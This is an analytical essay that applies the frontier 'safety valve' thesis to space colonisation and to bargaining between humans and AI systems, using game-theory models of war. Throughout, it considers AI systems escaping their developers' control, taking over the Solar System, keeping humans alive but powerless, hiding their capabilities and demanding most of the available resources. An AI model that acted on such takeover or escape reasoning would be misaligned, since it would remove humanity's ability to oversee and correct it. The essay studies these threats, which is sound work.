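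### Turner's frontier in space

In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people could live in giant rotating cylinders made from lunar and asteroid material. He argued, most fully in *The High Frontier*, that these colonies would relieve crowding, pollution and energy shortages on Earth without repressive government.

The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin modelled his case directly on Turner's. In *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994), he argued that Western society was losing its vigour because it lacked a frontier, and that Mars could supply one. Workers there would be scarce, so settlers would invent labour-saving machines that Earth could use too. His argument is mostly Turner's broad claim about character, with an indirect safety valve that works through technology.

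A direct valve to Mars is implausible. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so rockets would have to carry some 190,000 people a day to hold it steady. Zubrin's indirect valve depends on a shortage of human labour, which might never arise if AI-run machines built the colony.

In a 2021 talk that Crawford (2022) discusses in *Brightening the Skies*, Zubrin also argued that colonies would stay free because nobody would choose to emigrate to a tyrannical one. But leaving a colony would be harder than choosing one. The employer in Ljusne controlled his workers' homes, and the operator of a Martian colony could control its residents' air as well. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell pointed out after the talk that a totalitarian government might found a colony itself.

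### Deudney's warning and Crawford's reply

The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects colonies to bring war and tyranny. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he supports using space for science, asteroid defence and checking compliance with arms treaties, but he wants to delay colonisation for at least several centuries. Colonies might fight Earth or one another over resources, and people who can divert an asteroid from Earth can also aim one at it. Deudney also argues that independent colonies would give a world government a reason to become a military state, which it would mostly lack if it had no outside enemies.

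Crawford, a planetary scientist, replies that colonies could belong to a federation from the start, as new American states did. The United States grew from 13 states to 50, and he credits its constitution with preventing many wars between them. Distance need not be an obstacle within the Solar System, where a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, a message could take weeks to get from New Hampshire to Georgia.

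Crawford admits one "significant exception" to the American peace, the Civil War. It is a serious problem for his argument because the states fought partly over what to allow in new territory. A dispute over a federation's frontier can therefore spread to its centre. His point about distance also fails beyond the Solar System, since a message to the nearest star takes more than four years. It may fail at shorter distances for AI systems, because the 20-minute wait for a signal from Mars would be like two weeks to a system that thought a thousand times faster than a person.

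### Could AI systems leave instead of fighting?

An AI system needs no air or food, and it could wait out a long flight. Suppose control of Earth and everything beyond it is worth 100 to such a system, and it has an even chance of winning a war for control but gets nothing if it loses. War is then worth 50 to it on average. If it could leave in peace and build something worth 60 elsewhere, leaving would be better. This is the direct valve applied to AI, and it works only if the system can achieve its aims elsewhere. A system whose aim was to change how people live would gain little by leaving.

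Leaving Earth would also be expensive for an AI system. Free land covered only a small part of the cost of an American farm, and unclaimed asteroids would cover only a small part of the cost of a factory in space. The system would first need rockets, chips and mining equipment, which humans own.

An AI's owners would have good reasons to stop it from leaving. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that under present law an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete or retrain it, and can forbid any bargain it tries to make with others. Even a successful escape might change little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines an AI that runs off to the woods with one solar panel and bothers nobody. In his 2024 essay, republished as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth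 a little*, he says that its developer would call this a failure and build another. The new AI would take the old one's place, much as Irish immigrants took the places of workers who went west.

The best destination for an AI system leaving Earth is also close enough to cause conflict. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. Mass stores energy, and the energy available to a computer limits how fast it can calculate. The nearest other star is about 4.25 light-years away, a journey of more than 40 years at a tenth of light speed. An AI system that left Earth might therefore go no further than an orbit around the Sun, and could end up competing with Earth for sunlight.

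The closest historical parallel is Russia after the conquest of the Volga, when landowners persuaded the state to stop their peasants from leaving. AI developers would have a similar motive to stop their systems from leaving, and governments would have another, because a system that left peacefully could come back much stronger.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Even if AI systems took over the Solar System, they might leave humans alone because doing so would cost them almost nothing. Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr². At Earth's distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The share that reaches Earth is therefore

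πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that much of its income.

Yudkowsky replies that superintelligences would not spare Earth's sunlight just because it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He would spend it on something he wanted, but being rich does not make him want any particular thing. MIRI's essay concludes that superintelligences that did not care about humans would likewise take the last half-billionth of the sunlight.

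This is a convincing reply to people who rely only on the size of the Solar System. A commenter on the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted it for AIs that do not care about people. The dispute is over whether AIs would care slightly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that they might, as humans often care a little about weaker creatures, and that very little concern would be enough. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of everything else it could have would gain more than it lost by leaving the gap.

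Yudkowsky allows for this exception but thinks it makes the size of the Solar System irrelevant. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive with far less than a whole star. But size still affects how much the AI would have to care, because if Earth were all it had, sparing the planet would mean giving up everything, and slight concern would not be enough.

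The argument that AI systems would give up little by sparing humans has the same weakness. The systems would start on Earth, where they would compete with people for land and electricity. Sparing humans might become a small sacrifice only after the most dangerous period had passed.

Sunlight may not be an AI's main loss from sparing humans either. Suppose that leaving humans free carried a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival AI that took everything. The expected loss would be about 2,200 times the value of Earth's sunlight. An AI that cared slightly about people might avoid that risk by keeping them alive but powerless.

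This mechanism depends less on open space than on how much the AI holds. Earth is a tiny share of a large total, whether or not any space remains unclaimed. If slight concern for humans protected them before the frontier closed, it could go on protecting them afterwards, because the AI would still give up little by sparing them. This is an inference, and it assumes that the AI's concern lasted and that no other holder wanted Earth.

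### Could humans pay for their share?

Humans might instead offer something in return for the sunlight. The usual argument rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same food. If Freedonia makes all the buns for both countries and Sylvania makes three-quarters of the hot dogs, they can trade so that each gets as much food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

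The example assumes that both countries will survive and keep their land and workers. Suppose humans could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 5 to an AI, while the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth 100. Trade would bring the AI at most 5, so it would gain more by taking the sunlight unless doing so cost it more than 95. Yudkowsky compares humans to the horses that cars replaced, whose work no longer paid for their hay, and to Native Americans, whose land Europeans often valued more than their trade. The Cherokee, for example, farmed and traded with their neighbours, but Georgia's planters still wanted their land.

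Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about human labour. They argue that AI systems might find their time so valuable that they would pay people to do less valuable work. That could keep people employed for a long time, but it would not secure their property. Humans have more to offer early on, while they still own the computers and can enforce their claims.

### Gains worth keeping the peace for

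Salib and Goldstein's main argument is about conflict in that earlier period. They start from a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by humans, since either would prevent it from pursuing its goals. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order matters.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
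| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Games with this structure are called *prisoner's dilemmas*.

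Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract to keep the peace, because whoever won a war would control the courts. But they could make smaller deals that a court could enforce, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Each deal would benefit both sides, and a war would end all future deals. Rights would also give an AI something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

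Suppose peace brings each side an extra T in future trade. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, while keeping the peace is now worth 3,000 + T. Once T is above 2,000, each side prefers peace if it trusts the other. With T at 2,500, it should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of being attacked is below one-third. With T at 4,000, that threshold rises to two-thirds. These figures extend Salib and Goldstein's starting table and are not their own estimates. Trade therefore seems to make peace possible without guaranteeing it, because two sides that fear each other enough will still fight.

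Open space could raise T by providing more to build and exchange, but it would also make victory more valuable. If it multiplied every number in the table by ten, attacking a peaceful partner would bring 50,000 and peace would bring 30,000, so both sides would still attack. Space favours peace only if humans and AI systems can get more from it together than the winner could alone. At first they probably could, since humans would control the launch sites and much of the industry. It is harder to see what humans would add once AI systems had their own factories on the asteroids.

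Salib and Goldstein similarly limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power", which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but weak enough to risk losing a war. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans. They expect most systems to have moderate power in the short and medium term.

Distance would weaken the incentive to trade as well. A court on Earth could do little to enforce a contract at another star. Growth from expansion also slows early, so promises of new territory would become much less persuasive while most of the universe was still empty.

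### A race for the open space

Governments may not leave space open for long. Hanson assumed in his colonization model that no central authority could hold settlers to a common plan, but in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* he argues that such an authority would have strong reasons to try. He expects a powerful world government within a few centuries, one that might limit population growth, restrain economic competition and keep people's values from drifting. Independent colonies could undo all of this, so the government would want either to ban colonies beyond a certain distance or to control them tightly.

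Control would be difficult, because a single colony that broke free and kept expanding could cancel out every success elsewhere. If each colony had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking free, the chance that none would do so is 37 percent with 100 colonies and about one in 23,000 with 1,000. A ban on all distant colonies might look safer. Hanson's argument about human governments doesn't rely on his speculation that UFOs are aliens enforcing such a ban, but it does require a world government, which may never exist.

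A government that feared AI would have even more reason to impose a ban. Space would then be empty but closed to AI systems, as cheap land in Wakefield's colonies was meant to be closed to new labourers.

Rivals who could not agree on a ban might race instead. One recent argument about space governance divides the competition into three stages, for control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy and finally of the galaxy. Whoever won an early stage could prevent the later ones. The second stage matters because the first solar collectors could power the machines that build more. In one 31-year plan to build collectors from the planet Mercury, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last four years. On one estimate, a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the first builder to catch up, or $40 billion if the first had spent $500 million.

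One proponent of this argument guesses that the long-term future depends about 70 percent on the contest on Earth, 30 percent on the contest for the Sun, and almost not at all on the galaxy. He calls these probabilities subjective, and his estimates of building times are hardly more certain. Critics reply that anyone with self-replicating factories would see the danger of waiting, so rivals would start at nearly the same time. A second objection is that growth on Earth might decide the contest before anyone reached the Sun, but a race on Earth would be no less dangerous.

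American homesteads differed in that a family's 160 acres did not give it the means to seize the next county. Kansas is a closer comparison, because each side expected early settlement there to help decide which was stronger nationally. If early claims in space make later ones much easier, open space is more likely to start a fight than to prevent one. This inference rests on Kansas and on uncertain engineering, but it applies to humans and AI systems as much as to rival states.

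### Who could use the frontier?

On Earth, a frontier helped only people who could reach it and were free to go. AI systems could reach space more easily than humans, since they could travel light and work without life support, but they are not free to go while they are legally property. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would bring them closer to that freedom, because an AI that could own money and make contracts could try to buy its passage.

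Humans are in the opposite position. Most are legally free to emigrate, but few could survive away from Earth without a lot of equipment. If AI systems became the stronger side, people trying to escape them would travel more slowly than they could and might depend on ships that only AI systems could maintain, so unclaimed galaxies would add little to humans' bargaining power.

A frontier that only AI systems could use might even worsen humans' terms. Suppose the two sides could produce 100 by cooperating or 20 each alone, and humans receive 30 percent of the surplus from cooperation. The surplus is 60, so humans get 20 plus 18, or 38. If open space lets AI systems get 60 by leaving, the surplus falls to 20 and humans get only 26. Although the AI systems would have less reason to fight, they would also have less reason to offer humans a good deal.

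## Human–AI bargaining after everything is claimed

Once the reachable universe is fully claimed, dividing it is zero-sum. Humans and AI systems would still have a reason not to fight, because a war would leave less to divide. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they would do better to agree on a similar division and avoid the damage.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they fight instead of agreeing on a split, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting, even $69 and $31.

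### The shares both sides would accept

Suppose that humans and an AI side are dividing everything, and that the winner of a war would take it all. The AI side would win with probability p. War would cost it c_A and cost humans c_H, both measured as fractions of the total. The AI side can then expect p − c_A from a war, and humans can expect 1 − p − c_H. Both prefer peace if the AI side's share, x, satisfies

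p − c_A < x < p + c_H

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. If p is 0.8, c_A is 0.05 and c_H is 0.1, the AI side's share must lie between 75 and 90 percent, which leaves humans 10 to 25 percent. The width of the range is c_A + c_H, here 15 percentage points.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. Losing every factory in the Solar System might matter very little to an AI side that could win a billion galaxies, so c_A could be far below 0.05. If c_A were zero, humans could keep no more than 20 percent.

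The AI side's attitude to risk could matter more. The formula assumes that the AI side values its last galaxy as much as its first. Suppose instead that each additional galaxy is worth less to it, so that it values a share at the square root of its size. An 80 percent chance of winning everything is then worth 0.8 to it, the same as a certain 64 percent. It would rather let humans keep 35 percent than fight, even if war wasted nothing.

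In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses Ben Garfinkel's similar argument that people lose interest in conflict as they grow richer because they value each extra dollar less. Assadi points out that this is a fact about present human psychology and might change. It also need not be true of AI systems.

Some things are also hard to divide, such as Earth, which both sides might want. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is not a separate reason for war, because the sides could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them. The difficulty is making the loser accept the result. If humans lost Earth in a lottery, they would still be living on it and might fight anyway.

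### What the frontier adds to the cost of war

Fearon does not discuss open frontiers, so adding one to his model is an inference, and the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose that before closure, a war would have kept the AI side from settling some territory. If the AI side values that loss at 0.1, c_A rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The AI side would then accept as little as 65 percent, and humans could keep up to 35 percent.

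A 30 percent share for humans would be stable while the frontier was open. Once it closed, the AI side would have no expansion to lose by going to war. The smallest share it would accept would return to 75 percent, so it would prefer war to the 70 percent it had. This is close to what the safety-valve thesis predicts.

The effect may be small, though. By Ord's estimates of how quickly galaxies move out of reach, a war would have to delay the AI side by roughly half a billion years for it to lose a tenth of them. A ten-year war would put almost none out of reach. A loss of 0.1 is plausible mainly if a rival is ready to take the territory, or if the AI side cares much more about the near future than the distant one.

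Open space can also make the losses from war smaller relative to the prize. If a war would destroy AI property worth 5 and the total at stake is 100, c_A is 0.05. If the frontier raises the total to 1,000 and the winner gets all of it, c_A falls to 0.005, and the most that humans could keep falls from 25 percent to 20.5 percent. Open space therefore protects humans if a war would delay the AI side's expansion, but endangers them if a war would decide who gets to expand.

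Humans would also have expansion to lose. If this raised their wartime losses from 0.1 to 0.2, they would gain nothing on average by fighting, and the AI side could demand almost everything. A wider range of acceptable deals makes war easier to avoid, but it doesn't guarantee the weaker side a good share.

### Giving way instead of fighting

A division that becomes unstable at closure need not lead to war. In the example, humans hold 30 percent, but a war would be worth only 10 percent to them. They would much rather give up slightly more than 5 points, which would leave the AI side with nothing to gain by fighting. Powell shows that if war is destructive, both sides know the odds and the odds are steady, the side content with the present division will always concede enough to prevent war, however much that takes.

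Disagreement about the odds can prevent such a deal. If the AI side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will insist on 85 percent of the total. If humans think they have a 35 percent chance, they will insist on 25 percent. Those demands add up to 110 percent, so no split can satisfy both sides.

Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake by describing its strength, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the description and the details would have helped them prepare.

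AI systems might have similar reasons to hide their capabilities. Technological maturity would help a little, because neither side could invent a secret weapon, but each could still conceal its plans and forces. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in any particular case. Models like these can therefore show, at best, when war becomes more likely.

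### Fear of a worse bargain later

The odds will shift while AI systems are improving. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because the side that will grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. Powell shows when such a problem leads to war.

Suppose there are two periods, with resources worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Humans have a 0.4 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.1 chance in the second. Whoever wins, each side loses a tenth of whatever is still at stake by fighting.

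If humans fight now, the stake is 11, and they can expect 4.4 minus costs of 1.1, or 3.3. If they wait and fight in the second period, they can expect 1 minus costs of 1, or nothing, so an AI side that gave them only what they could get by fighting would give them nothing in that period. Peace would therefore be worth at most 1 to humans, even if they received everything in the first period, and they would do better to fight now.

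The AI side could promise to be more generous, but humans would have no reason to believe a promise that left it with less than the 8 it could get by fighting in the second period (9 minus losses of 1). The most it can credibly offer them is 2, which raises the value of peace to 3, still below 3.3.

The war wastes 2.2 of the 11 units, and both sides would do better under a deal that gave humans 4 and the AI side 7. But at least 3 of the humans' 4 would have to come in the second period. The AI side would then get at most 7, but it could get 8 by fighting, so it would break the deal.

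Powell's general condition for war, simplified by leaving out any preference for earlier rewards, is

F_later − F_now > S

Here F is what the side growing stronger could get by fighting, and S is what peace saves. In the example, the AI side's F rises by 2.5, from 5.5 to 8, and this increase is more than the 2.2 that peace saves.

Humans start this war, perhaps by trying to shut the AI systems down. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried that a more powerful Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

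A rising side can reduce the danger of war by giving away some of its new strength. European powers once practiced "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. If the AI side transferred enough power to keep the human chance of winning at 0.13, its best credible promise would be just enough to prevent the war. If humans expected to receive only their fighting value later, the transfer would have to keep their chance at 0.33.

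### Closure could make power steadier

Closure could remove much of this danger. If nobody can claim new territory or invent anything important, neither side has an obvious way to pull ahead. Suppose the human chance of winning stays at 0.4 in both periods. Waiting no longer weakens humans, because they could still expect 3 from fighting in the second period, and even an ungenerous AI side would have to give them that much. Another 0.3 in the first period would bring their total to 3.3, which is what they could expect from fighting at once. The AI side would have 7.7, well above the 5.5 it could expect from a war, so it could offer humans a little more and still do much better than by fighting.

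On this argument, the dangerous time comes before closure, which is almost the opposite of what the safety-valve thesis predicts. Powell's mechanism requires a large and rapid shift in power, and growth from new territory soon slows, so much of the danger from expansion would pass early. The most rapid shifts would probably come from new technology, while nearly all of space was still open.

Closure therefore leaves the AI side with less to lose by fighting and lets it demand a larger share. It also makes the balance of power steadier, which gives humans less reason to strike first. War could become less likely even as humans end up with worse terms. This is an inference from the two models, which Fearon and Powell built to explain wars between states.

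### When territory is a source of strength

Power could start shifting again if territory changed hands after closure. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They might settle by giving the first country 60 percent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it could then demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon thinks this distrust may have contributed to the Winter War, which both sides wanted to avoid.

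The concession that kept the peace in the earlier example has the same weakness. Humans gave up about 5 points to satisfy an AI side with a 0.8 chance of winning. If the extra territory raises that chance to 0.85, the AI side's minimum rises from 75 to 80 percent, and it can ask for 5 more points. Through repeated concessions like this, humans could lose nearly everything without a war.

Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which a sequence like this stays peaceful because the stronger side keeps each demand just small enough for the other side to accept. War becomes possible if a single piece of territory changes the odds abruptly, as a mountain pass might. The Sun could have the same effect for humans, since whoever controlled it could threaten everyone living nearby.

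### Could a treaty enforce itself?

One way to make the stronger side keep its word is to require a deposit. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and his colleagues for countries that sign environmental treaties to place large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the terms. A peace treaty could work the same way. But whoever held the deposit would have to be safe from both sides, which would be hard to arrange if one of them could win a war against everyone else.

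The two sides could also build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. Each side would then have to trust the other's engineering. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard that could be. It asked for nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked sound but secretly gave false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Humans checking code from a much more capable AI system would face a harder task than inspectors checking another country's code.

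Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe a more powerful kind of enforcer in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would store its goals digitally and use error correction to keep them exact. If its AI systems seemed to be drifting from those goals, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask for its judgement, or consult many copies and follow the majority. Copies on different planets would protect the institution from local disasters.

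An institution like this could solve the commitment problem by punishing whichever side broke the agreement. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible. It would require a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, and support from a large majority of the world's economic and military powers at the start.

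The timing of negotiations would matter a great deal to humans. In the two-period example, they could negotiate the institution's rules while they had a 0.4 chance of winning a war, or wait until that chance had fallen to 0.1. The institution would then preserve whatever they had agreed to, including any mistakes. It might also close the frontier itself, for the reasons Hanson gives about a world government.

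### Defence, weapons, energy and trade

The bargaining range after closure depends heavily on military and economic conditions. The table changes one condition at a time in the first example, in which humans hold 30 percent when the frontier closes. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Condition | Change to the example | Human share both sides accept | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure alone | None | 10–25% | Renegotiation |
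| Cheap defence | AI side wins 50% of wars it starts and 95% of wars humans start | Up to 55% | Peace |
| Weapons that ruin both sides | War costs each side 0.3 | Up to 50% | Peace |
| Advantage in striking first | AI side wins 90% of the time if it attacks and 70% if humans do | None | War |
| Continuing trade | War costs AI side a further 0.1 | 10–35% | Peace |

If defence took few resources, the existing division would be secure whether or not it was fair. A human share of 2 percent would be as safe as one of 30 percent. Assadi compares this to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists widespread space settlement among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects. Humans would therefore need to secure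 a good share before the frontier closed. They would also need to control their own defences, because AI systems that ran those defences could take over what they were guarding.

**Weapons.** Destructive weapons help keep the peace if the victim can strike back, but they are much more dangerous if a first strike can prevent retaliation. Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot build trust between them, because the one who trusts too much may be killed. In the table, the AI side insists on 85 percent and humans insist on 20 percent because of what each could win by striking first, so no division satisfies both.

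If most humans still lived on Earth, they would be more exposed to a surprise attack than AI systems spread across many stars. In Hanson's account of space settlement, targets can evade long-range weapons more easily by moving unpredictably, but a planet cannot do this. An AI side that could wreck Earth with little loss to itself could also raise c_H without raising c_A, which would let it demand more.

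The total to be divided would eventually begin to shrink, because a society can use stored energy only once. Suppose humans start with 30 percent of the stock and use 2 percent of their remaining share in each period, while the AI side uses 1 percent of its own. After 100 periods, humans would hold about 13 percent of what is left. Their odds of winning a war would probably fall as well. A shift this gradual is more likely to lead to repeated renegotiation than to war.

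Guarding the stock could be a bigger problem. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Powell shows that this reasoning can hold even if the odds of winning never change. When both sides are very patient, at least one will prefer war if their combined military spending takes a larger share of resources than a war would destroy. For example, if each side spends 4 percent of the total on defence for ever and a war would destroy 5 percent, at least one side would do better to fight once and stop paying. After closure, the sides might have to guard their territory for billions of years, so this mechanism favours peace only if defence uses a very small share of resources.

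Even when the amount of matter is fixed, both sides can gain by trading if they want different things. Suppose humans own a bright star that is worth 10 to them and 14 to the AI side, which wants a lot of energy quickly. The AI side owns a dim, long-lived star that is worth 10 to it and 14 to humans, who want somewhere to live for a very long time. If they swap, each gains 4.

A single swap would not prevent a war for long, because once it was over, neither side would have further gains to lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade and peace depends on continuing gains, and at technological maturity an AI side might have little use for human work. One possible source of continuing gains is mutual insurance, with each side agreeing to help the other after a local disaster. If some continuing exchange were worth 0.1 to the AI side, humans could keep up to 35 percent, the same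 limit as when the frontier was open.

### Would there still be two sides?

All these examples treat "humans" and "AI" as if each were a single actor. Powell shows that a split within one side can cause a war that the side as a whole would rather avoid.

Suppose one group of systems controls the AI side, and gets 70 percent of that side's resources while in charge but would get 30 percent if it lost control. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in charge under peace and a 90 percent chance after a victory. The AI side would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy a tenth of all resources. The AI side as a whole would accept 72 percent of the total, and humans would give up as much as 82 percent. But the group in charge would want its side to get at least 95 percent, because victory would also help the group keep power.

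The line between humans and AI might not last either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider *whole-brain emulation*, the copying of a human mind onto a computer. An emulated person might remember a childhood on Earth but compete with AI systems for computing power. They also allow for a future of computing processes with few distinct individuals, which would leave no clear sides to bargain.

Conflict after closure might therefore be between mixed groups. Some AI systems might help biological humans defend their territory against other AI systems and emulated people who wanted its energy. Africans and settlers formed similar alliances with each other on South Africa's open frontier. The bargaining range would still apply to any two groups that could each make and keep an agreement, but humans' chance of winning would depend largely on their allies.

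Competition could also change what those allies wanted. Assadi suggests that digital minds could become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers, and that they could evolve quickly because they would be easy to copy and modify. If their numbers kept growing while resources stayed fixed, income per head could fall back to subsistence. Groups that used energy to protect biological humans might then be outcompeted by groups that used it all to copy themselves. Assadi sees three possible ways to stop this competition: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or defences good enough to let a group ignore its rivals.
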